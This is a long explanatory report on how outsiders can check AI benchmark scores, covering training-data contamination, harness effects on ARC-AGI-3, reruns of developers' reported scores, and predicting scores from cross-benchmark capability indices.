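Membership tests try to tell whether a model trained on one particular passage. A well-known one, Min-K%, relies on the fact that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey, describes the procedure. The evaluator takes the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probability, averages their log-probabilities, and concludes that the model trained on the passage if the average is above a set threshold. A variant called Min-K%++ first rescales each token's log-probability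 to

(log *p* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of the tokens that could have come next.

Tests of whether a model was trained on a given passage often do little better than chance. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several on models of up to 12 billion parameters with known training data, and most barely beat guessing. One reason is that a model sees each passage only a few times among a huge number of others, and another is that unseen passages often closely resemble seen ones. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for a medical model: Min-K% scored about 0.51 and Min-K%++ at most 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

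Duan and colleagues found that where membership tests had seemed to work, the seen and unseen passages came from different periods, so the tests may only have picked up differences in date. Evaluators face the same problem if they compare an old benchmark with newly written questions. The ordering test avoids this problem because it compares the benchmark only with shuffled versions of itself.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that a stronger membership test easily beats guessing on pretrained models. The test requires training reference models for comparison, which few outsiders could afford to do for a frontier model.

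### Qwen2.5 and the truncated MATH-500 questions

Evaluators who can see only a model's answers can give it the start of a question and check whether the model supplies the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 this way. The table shows how often each model completed a question word for word from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
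|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some question endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 question, Llama completed 17.8% exactly. But if Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it should also have completed some from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which appeared after its training, and it completed none. This is strong evidence that Qwen was exposed to the older benchmarks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the test and found similar results, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B.

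The effect of memorization on the score is harder to establish. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer to 41.2% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 40% of each problem, so it must have memorized many answers. But it might have solved many of those problems without having memorized them.

Much of the argument about how these traces affect scores concerns an odd result from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points when rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Random rewards often failed to improve the scores of Llama and OLMo models.

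Wu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that training with random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards produced steady gains. Shao and colleagues argue instead that the training reinforced Qwen's tendency to reason in program code. The share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

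Replying in *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept that the questions leaked but doubt that the leak explains the gains. They tried random rewards on a set of reasoning problems called Operation. Qwen2.5-7B could not complete any of these problems from truncated versions, yet its score rose from 27.2% to 53.6%, while Llama's rose by 9 points. They argue that random rewards help whenever a model is already good at the type of task.

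Random rewards can therefore raise scores even on questions a model hasn't seen, so Qwen's gains are weaker evidence that it memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats Minerva Math as contaminated because random rewards changed the score so much, yet Qwen could complete almost none of the truncated Minerva questions. The dispute is about what the extra training added, and nobody in it has estimated what Qwen would have scored on MATH-500 if it had never seen the questions.

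The evidence suggests that the contamination was accidental. Wu, Zhang and colleagues note that public code repositories contain the problems with their solutions, and that removing them all from web data is very difficult. Qwen's developers do not seem to have replied directly, but their *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes an attempt to filter out MATH questions. The filter deleted a text only if it shared a run of 13 tokens with a question and the overlap in wording exceeded 60%. The report presents the 60% rule as a way to miss fewer copies, but adding a condition can only make a filter delete less.

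### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

For programming tasks, an evaluator can ask a model to recall the reference solution. OpenAI did this in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. It had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's number, description, reference fix and grading tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, and it could change its approach after each reply or write the first words of the model's answer. A judge model rated how much the replies revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI published one example for each model.

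Gemini 3 Flash's output contained the clearest trace of the benchmark. Given only a task number, the model produced details of the task's description and the complete fix, including the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers, none of which it could have guessed.

GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a description, which said that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and supplied the two lines of code that the real fix adds. OpenAI calls this the exact fix. The lines are right, but GPT-5.2 put them before a step that looks for the username elsewhere, and the real fix puts them after that step. The fragment also reveals much of the solution, though not the check for a missing password, which GPT-5.2 included.

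Claude Opus 4.5 identified the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word. The real fix deletes those lines, which were already in Astropy's public code, where any model attempting the task can read them. This shows that Opus 4.5 had memorized part of Astropy, but not necessarily that it had seen the fix.

OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It doesn't say how many tasks each model could reproduce, so the audit shows exposure but not its extent. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, none involving a complete fix.

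The evidence of an effect comes from tasks with faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not specify, such as the name of a function. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention, and the other 7 had various problems.

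A model that passes tests requiring details missing from the task description may have known the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework, had added this setting around version 4.1. If earlier exposure to the fixes explains all 31 successes, it raised the model's overall score by about 6 points through those tasks alone. However, OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one of them, and a strong model may sometimes guess the missing detail.

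If solving the 82 tasks that the audit judged faulty required knowing the original fix, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. CAISI has since measured 89.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the model passed at least 30 of the 82, and more if it failed any of the other 418. It may have recalled or guessed the fixes, or some of the faults may be less serious than the reviewers thought.

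The audit contains no evidence of intent. The tasks come from popular public projects, which many developers use as ordinary training data.

### Gemini 3 and the ARC colour code

ARC Prize found a subtler trace when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. People see ARC-AGI puzzles as coloured grids, but ARC Prize gives them to language models as grids of digits. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the prompt mentions neither the benchmark's name nor which colour each digit stands for. Gemini still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its written reasoning, as the benchmark does. A random guess from the ten colours would get both right about one time in 90. The standard colour codes for computer terminals don't explain the match, because they make 3 yellow and 6 cyan.

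Gemini's training data therefore almost certainly included material about ARC-AGI. This could have been the public puzzles, programs that solve them, articles about them or generated practice puzzles, all of which may use the same colours for the digits. The trace is not evidence that the data included the hidden test puzzles, and it can't be used to estimate the effect on the score. An evaluator could test for an effect by changing which colour each digit represents, which leaves the logic of most puzzles unchanged. A lower score would suggest that Gemini's original score depended on the familiar format.

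The ARC Prize Foundation leaves the question of intent open. Intent can rarely be determined from a model's answers, because deliberately training on these puzzles and collecting them with the rest of the web could produce similar models. The best evidence usually comes from developers' own accounts of their data, such as the Soofi team's and Cursor's explanations of their accidental leaks.

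## Running the same model under different test setups

An evaluator who can't inspect a model's training data can still rerun the model. If the evaluator changes only the harness, any change in the score beyond chance comes from the harness. It is harder to tell whether a harness that raises the score has been fitted to the test or simply lets the model work as its developer intended. ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented case, because the same models have played the same games under very different harnesses.

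### What the official harness discarded

A game in ARC-AGI-3 can take hundreds of moves, and the harness controls what the model sees before each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately, then gives a short visible reply with its move. In July 2026, ARC Prize's official harness kept the visible replies and the record of moves but discarded the private reasoning after every move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI argued that Sol had to work out the game again at each move and, later in the game, could no longer see its early moves.

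OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings of its Responses API, the interface programmers use to access its models. One setting keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Even if scores vary between games as much as possible, a 25-point rise is about two standard errors, so it is probably real.

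Smaller rules can affect scores as much as memory. In April, ARC Prize stopped a model when it had used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. ARC Prize considered the effect negligible, since a level finished that slowly scores at most 4%. But later levels count for more, and a model stopped early may never reach them. Suppose a model would need six times the human number of actions on the second of five levels, but would match people on the other four. Under the formula in *ARC-AGI-3*, it would score 87% for the game without the limit, and 7% if the limit ended its game on the second level.

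### Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games in two ways. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter uses the memory features the developer built for its model, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the score and cost for each effort setting.

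| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, provider adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

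One game is worth 1.8 points, so the adapter's best and worst scores differ by less than two games, which chance can explain. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses' best scores is too large to be chance, since the standard error of the 62.7% score is at most 6.5 points. Extra computation can't explain the gap either, because the adapter runs cost less. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

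With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. If that setting really turns private reasoning off, there was no reasoning to retain, so the 61-point gain at that setting must come from compaction or some other difference in how the two harnesses present the history.

Unexpectedly, the model also scored higher in the standard harness with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), a difference of a little over two standard errors. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through more of the problem in visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

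### Why 99.9% and 7.8% are not comparable

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the official harness, so the 92-point difference reflects both a better model and a more favourable setup. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra with its own harness, but not that Sol's score came from the official harness, which it had criticized five weeks earlier. TNW repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it.

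Most of the 92-point difference comes from the newer model, whether the model or the adapter is changed first. On the same harness without the adapter, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, so changing the model accounts for 55 points and adding the adapter for the other 37. The split would be different if the adapter came first. ARC Prize has not published a semi-private score for Sol with the adapter, but OpenAI's two settings added 25 points to Sol's public score, nearly tripling it. A similar gain on the semi-private games, in points or in proportion, would give Sol between 22% and 33%, and Astra would then lead by 67 to 77 points with both models on the adapter.

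### Whether the adapter is tuned to the test

OpenAI mainly argues that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A harness that discards the reasoning tests a setup that OpenAI's users rarely encounter. The comparison with human players also favours OpenAI's position, because people remember earlier plans without writing them down.

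ARC Prize replies that its standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game. In the prompt it published in April, it told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could save important information there. Astra did this extensively, using its own compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. Anyone can read these notes, whereas the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

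Note-taking is also useful outside the benchmark. OpenAI has added a feature to Codex that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of its work, because repeated summaries can lose details. The standard harness tests a practical skill, but its score depends heavily on that skill. Someone choosing a model for long coding jobs will learn more from the adapter score, as long as their software uses the same features.

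In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet proposes a rule for which harnesses are fair. He rejects harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that the developer did not create for ARC-AGI-3 and that all API users can switch on. The adapter meets these conditions. He acknowledges that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the evaluator reports the settings and cost.

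The choice of harness can change the ranking. In ARC Prize's December results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness at 81.2%, and its score in ARC Prize's results list is 97.7%, presumably with an adapter. Astra is therefore ahead with an adapter and Fable with the standard harness, although chance could explain either lead.

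A model can be tuned to a benchmark even when the harness is fair. In its July post and on its launch page, OpenAI does not say whether it trained Sol or Astra on ARC-AGI-3 games or similar ones. Its assurance that the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3" refers only to the two harness settings. Practice on similar games and broader ability could each have contributed to the 55-point rise from Sol to Astra on the standard harness. Running Astra under a second harness can't separate these explanations, because Astra's training is the same in both runs.

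### Harnesses built for the games

Other developers have written harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. One from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize uses this harness as its main example of engineering that fails to transfer to unseen games.

The Foundation's own account of the experiment doesn't quite support that reading. The researchers had built the Duke harness for three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. The success came on a variant of TR87 and the failure on BP35, neither of which was among them. The harness therefore did transfer to one unseen game, or at least to a version of it. Average scores on the three familiar games and the 22 unfamiliar ones, with and without the harness, would be much better evidence than these two examples.

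By August, several agents had scored at or near 100% on the public games. Sol's results are the most useful because the model and the 25 games stay the same while the harness changes.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two memory settings | 38.3% |
| Schema, with low-scoring games replayed | 95.4% |
| Agno, first play | 96.2% |
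| Agno, using notes from earlier plays | 94.8% to 100% |

In Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and plans with it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues disclose in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that when a game scored below 80, they replayed it at a higher effort setting and kept the better score. A second attempt can raise the average a lot even at the same effort setting. If a model had an 80% chance of a perfect score on each game and otherwise scored zero, keeping the better of two attempts would raise its average from 80% to 96%.

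The software company Agno gave its agent a tool for running Python code and had it write a manual for each game as it played. Bedi (2026) explains in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that both perfect scores came from "warm" runs, in which Sol began with manuals from earlier plays. Human testers had no such notes, so Sol's 96.2% on a first play is the fairer result. Even then, the agent's designers could have studied the public games.

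Bedi also gave Sol's manuals to Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose score rose from 37.3% to 96.4%. The 59-point gain is a useful estimate of how much prior knowledge of particular games can add without any change to the model's weights. Bedi argues that the manuals convey understanding rather than stored solutions, because Gemini still got stuck in the game with the most notes. That may be true, but working out the rules is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests, and the manuals supply many of those rules.

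Agno got official scorecards by replaying each agent's recorded moves on ARC Prize's server. The scorecards confirm that the moves produce the score, but replaying ARC Prize's script of human recordings could also produce a scorecard, so how the agent found the moves still has to be checked separately.

NVIDIA announced that AVO, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 100% on the public games. AVO stores its findings in a lasting memory, and a supervisor program redirects the model when it stops making progress. Above its post, NVIDIA advertised a rise "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". Further down, it warned that this was not a controlled comparison, because the effort setting and the rest of the setup also differed. The baseline also comes from different games, since ARC Prize measured Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize had time to test the model only at high effort.

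AVO's special features were not necessary for completing the games. NVIDIA borrowed ideas for its game interface from VISTA, another ARC-AGI-3 harness, which also completed all 183 public levels with Opus 5. AVO needed 6,624 actions, about 12% fewer than VISTA's 7,542.

### Separating general settings from fitted ones

The gain from a harness on a set of tasks is

gain = score with the harness − score with a plain harness

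for the same model at the same effort setting. A setting that helps the model work in general should produce a gain on unseen games and on other long tasks. A harness fitted to particular games should help only on those games. If the designers fitted it to the ARC-AGI-3 format, the gain should extend to hidden games but not to other benchmarks. Short questions can serve as a control for memory settings, since a model that answers in a single step has no earlier reasoning to retain.

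The adapter passes the first part of this test. It added 37 points to Astra's best score on semi-private games. Another company's model also improved, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon scoring 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. OpenAI says Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, but it gives no scores for those games with the memory settings turned off. It also says that a harness that dropped reasoning lowered its scores on an earlier benchmark, but it doesn't name the benchmark or give figures. The settings probably help on many long tasks, since OpenAI uses them in its products, but it hasn't published a comparison showing how much.

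By contrast, there is good evidence that AVO can do other work. NVIDIA first used the agent to speed up programs for its graphics chips. In a seven-day run, AVO wrote 40 versions of one such program, and the best were up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. But NVIDIA has published no score on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, so AVO's 100% on the public games could depend partly on an interface that suits them.

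A harness can score well on hidden games without being general. Frieder's competition agent, which did well on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, ran on Codex's software with a procedure for these games. It tried short batches of actions, then recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. Frieder didn't train any weights on the test games, though one of the selected entries used weights improved by reinforcement learning. Readers would need a score for the same model in a plain harness to tell how much the procedure added, and results on other benchmarks to tell whether it is useful beyond ARC-AGI-3.

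### Repeating developers' measurements

An outside evaluator can also check a developer's reported score by rerunning the benchmark. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It divided the difference between the reported score and its own score by the standard error of its own score, and treated a result above 1.96 or below -1.96 as significant. The table gives the results.

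| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

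None of the differences is significant. Mistral had published no GPQA score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. For the other seven models, the reported scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. The data are therefore consistent with honest reporting, or with slightly favourable setups.

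A single developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points to fail the test. Epoch's standard errors are also close to those obtained by treating the 198 questions as a sample from a larger pool. This approach is appropriate for estimating a model's ability, but too lenient for checking a reported score, because the developers and Epoch used the same questions. A stricter test would count only the variation between repeated runs.

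Such a check confirms the measurement but can't rule out contamination or task-family tuning, because their effects are in the model's weights no matter who runs the test. Passing on one benchmark also doesn't validate the score on another. Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch's check even though Meta had used a different version of the model for its LMArena rating.

A failed rerun is ambiguous too, as Epoch's much lower FrontierMath score for OpenAI's o3 showed.

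### OpenAI's revisions to Astra's launch scores

OpenAI revised some of its figures for Astra within hours of launching it on September 3, 2026. It published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it for reasons it said it could not disclose, and then reposted it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that five metrics had changed. The last column below gives the figures from a later copy of the page.

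| Metric | Model | First version | Evening of launch | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| | Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| ExploitBench, recent vulnerabilities | Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Coding | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
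| | Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

TNW judged that the changes mostly favoured Astra, but the first three metrics OpenAI revised have since returned to their original values. Of the two remaining changes, one raises Astra's score by 0.2 points and the other raises the scores of Anthropic's models by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run. It said it had made the fixes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance, and that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The FrontierMath percentages fit a test of 41 problems, which would make Fable 5.1's temporary fall four problems. A different setup or an unlucky run could cause a drop of that size.

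Before the launch, OpenAI also sent journalists a draft that gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. That score matches ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort, and the published 99.9% matches the adapter result at high effort. OpenAI probably replaced one genuine result with the best of six results.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", by which they meant rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model version and grading are often still changing shortbefore a launch. The restored figures make a lasting attempt to flatter Astra less likely, but they don't explain why the numbers changed. On the hallucination test, Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8, which looks more like a change in grading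 or setup than a lucky run for one model.

Reuel and Hardy also complained that Astra's system card omitted the number of items in that test. With fewer than about 475 items, chance alone could explain the drop from 4.2% to 2%.

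## Whether a score fits the model's results on other benchmarks

An outsider can also check a published score without running the model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so an outsider can estimate a model's score on one from its results on the others. The difference between the reported score and the estimate is the residual. If a developer reports 80% and the estimate is 60%, the residual is 20 points, and tuning is one possible explanation.

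Epoch AI measured how similarly benchmarks rank models using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between those from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI warns that correlations look higher when the data cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Launch tables mostly compare models of about the same age, which benchmarks may rank less similarly.

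### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's benchmark results into a single number. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' own figures for the other 14, most of which are older tests.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links the index to a score:

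expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. All three are estimated together from all the scores, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

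ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively, so the same gain in capability raises the ARC-AGI-1 score much more than the WeirdML score.

| ECI | Expected ARC-AGI-1 score | Expected WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

Real scores scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 2*σ*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)), where *μ* is the expected score and *σ* is the benchmark's standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. The scatter shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so a residual of 5 points is more unusual at 95% than at 50%.

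Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an earlier version to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers checked the predictions against the same scores they had used for fitting, so predictions of new scores would probably be less accurate.

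### How much one factor explains

The ECI assumes that one number can describe a model. Principal component analysis can test this by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models (the first component), then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half the variation in the index's data in 2025. Every benchmark listed for that component had a positive weight, which is why Epoch calls it general capability.

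Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), two Microsoft researchers, found a stronger first factor. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, they collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible scores existed, so they analysed several smaller sets of models and benchmarks with no missing scores.

| Benchmarks in block | Models in block | First factor | First two factors |
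|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are high partly because the blocks are small. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, however many benchmarks there are, so two factors would explain much of the variation even in random scores. Better evidence for a general factor is that 131 of the 133 benchmarks in the full collection correlate positively with it.

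The number of factors also depends on the choice of models and tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite one earlier study that found three factors and another that found one. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that cover too few of the relevant abilities.

In the Microsoft data, the second factor separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, citing the experiment that gave 61 models equal practice, note that this factor may partly reflect how much practice each model has had with a type of task. If it does, adding the factor makes predictions more accurate but tuning harder to detect, because the predicted scores already include some of the effect of tuning.

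### BenchPress and its errors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used their collection to build BenchPress, which estimates missing scores. It first converts each percentage *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)) and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then calculates

predicted value = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The two *u* values describe the model and the two *v* values describe the benchmark. Finally, BenchPress converts the result back to a percentage.

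When the researchers hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to decide whether a test is worth running, but the errors vary widely. A range that contains the true score 90% of the time is about 27 points wide, so a score would have to beat its prediction by about 14 points to fall above it. Qwen3.5's developers reported scores on 40 language benchmarks at its release. About four of those scores would fall outside their ranges even if nothing unusual had happened, probably two of them on the high side.

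The researchers also predicted 27 newly released models' scores from older models' scores and a few of each new model's own results. The median error was 4.8 points with five known results per model and 2.6 with ten. The second figure understates the error because the calculation counts the known results as perfect predictions. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had 21 scores. With ten of them known and counted as zero error, its median error of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of the 11 real errors.

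Most of the scores in the collection come from developers' publications, so BenchPress estimates what a developer would probably report. If most developers use favourable setups, the estimate will be just as favourable.

### Predicting o3's ARC-AGI score

OpenAI's o3 makes a useful test case, because OpenAI trained the December 2024 version on ARC-AGI puzzles but said it had not directly trained the April 2025 version on them. Epoch AI gives the April version an ECI of 147.06, with a 90% range of 145.34 to 148.51. The expected ARC-AGI-1 score is therefore

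1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × (147.06 − 145.4))) ≈ 59%

The uncertainty in the ECI alone gives a range of 50% to 66%. The benchmark's own scatter adds to this, with a standard deviation of about 10 points if *σ* is 0.1, the value that Epoch's model starts from for a typical benchmark. Together, the two sources of error give a 90% range of roughly 41% to 77%.

ARC Prize measured 53% for the April version at medium effort, 6 points below the prediction and well within the range. A small shortfall is expected because the index uses each model's best result across settings.

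If the December version's general capability was about the same as the April version's, its lower score of 75.7% is 17 points above the prediction and just inside the range, while its higher score of 87.5% is 29 points above and clearly outside it. The extra computation used for the higher score could explain it as well as tuning could. A score of 75.7% would be expected from a model with an ECI of about 151, slightly higher than that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

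This check is too coarse to show whether the 300 or so training puzzles helped. They could have added 10 points to the December score without pushing it outside the range. The prediction is also not fully independent of the score, because o3's ECI was probably calculated partly from its ARC-AGI result. A stricter check would recalculate the ECI without that result.

### What a large residual can mean

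A score well above the predicted one may reflect tuning, real specialization or a favourable harness. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two companies optimize for different things.

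Results on related benchmarks can help decide between the explanations. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component gave high weights to several tests of long tasks, including office work, operating a computer and building factories in the game *Factorio*. Claude models scored highest on this component, hence the name "Claudiness". A strength that extends across such different tests looks more like a specialism than practice for one benchmark. However, the component was only borderline significant, and a developer could have practised for several of these tests.

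Whether a model looks tuned to particular benchmarks also depends on which model it is compared with. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked as if it might be tuned when compared with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but its results look much like those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI also tested.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% |
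| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 44% | 41% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 32% | 46% |

GPT-5.4 mini is also close to Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, and it trails Opus by even more than V4 Pro does on PortBench, so this pattern is not peculiar to DeepSeek. Perhaps cheaper models generally learn mathematics and science more easily than long programming tasks, or perhaps both companies tuned to similar public tests. V4 Pro's largest lead over GPT-5.4 mini is 7 points, on one mathematics competition.

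### Tuning for every benchmark at once

Residuals cannot reveal tuning that raises scores on all the benchmarks together. Suppose a developer takes a model with an ECI of 140 and trains it on tasks that resemble those in every popular benchmark. Its ARC-AGI-1 score rises from 25% to 72%, its WeirdML score rises from 39% to 59%, and its other scores rise too. Its ECI is now 150, and every score matches the one predicted from that ECI, just as if the model had become more capable in general. The tuning would show up only on a benchmark the developer had overlooked, where the model would score below the prediction.

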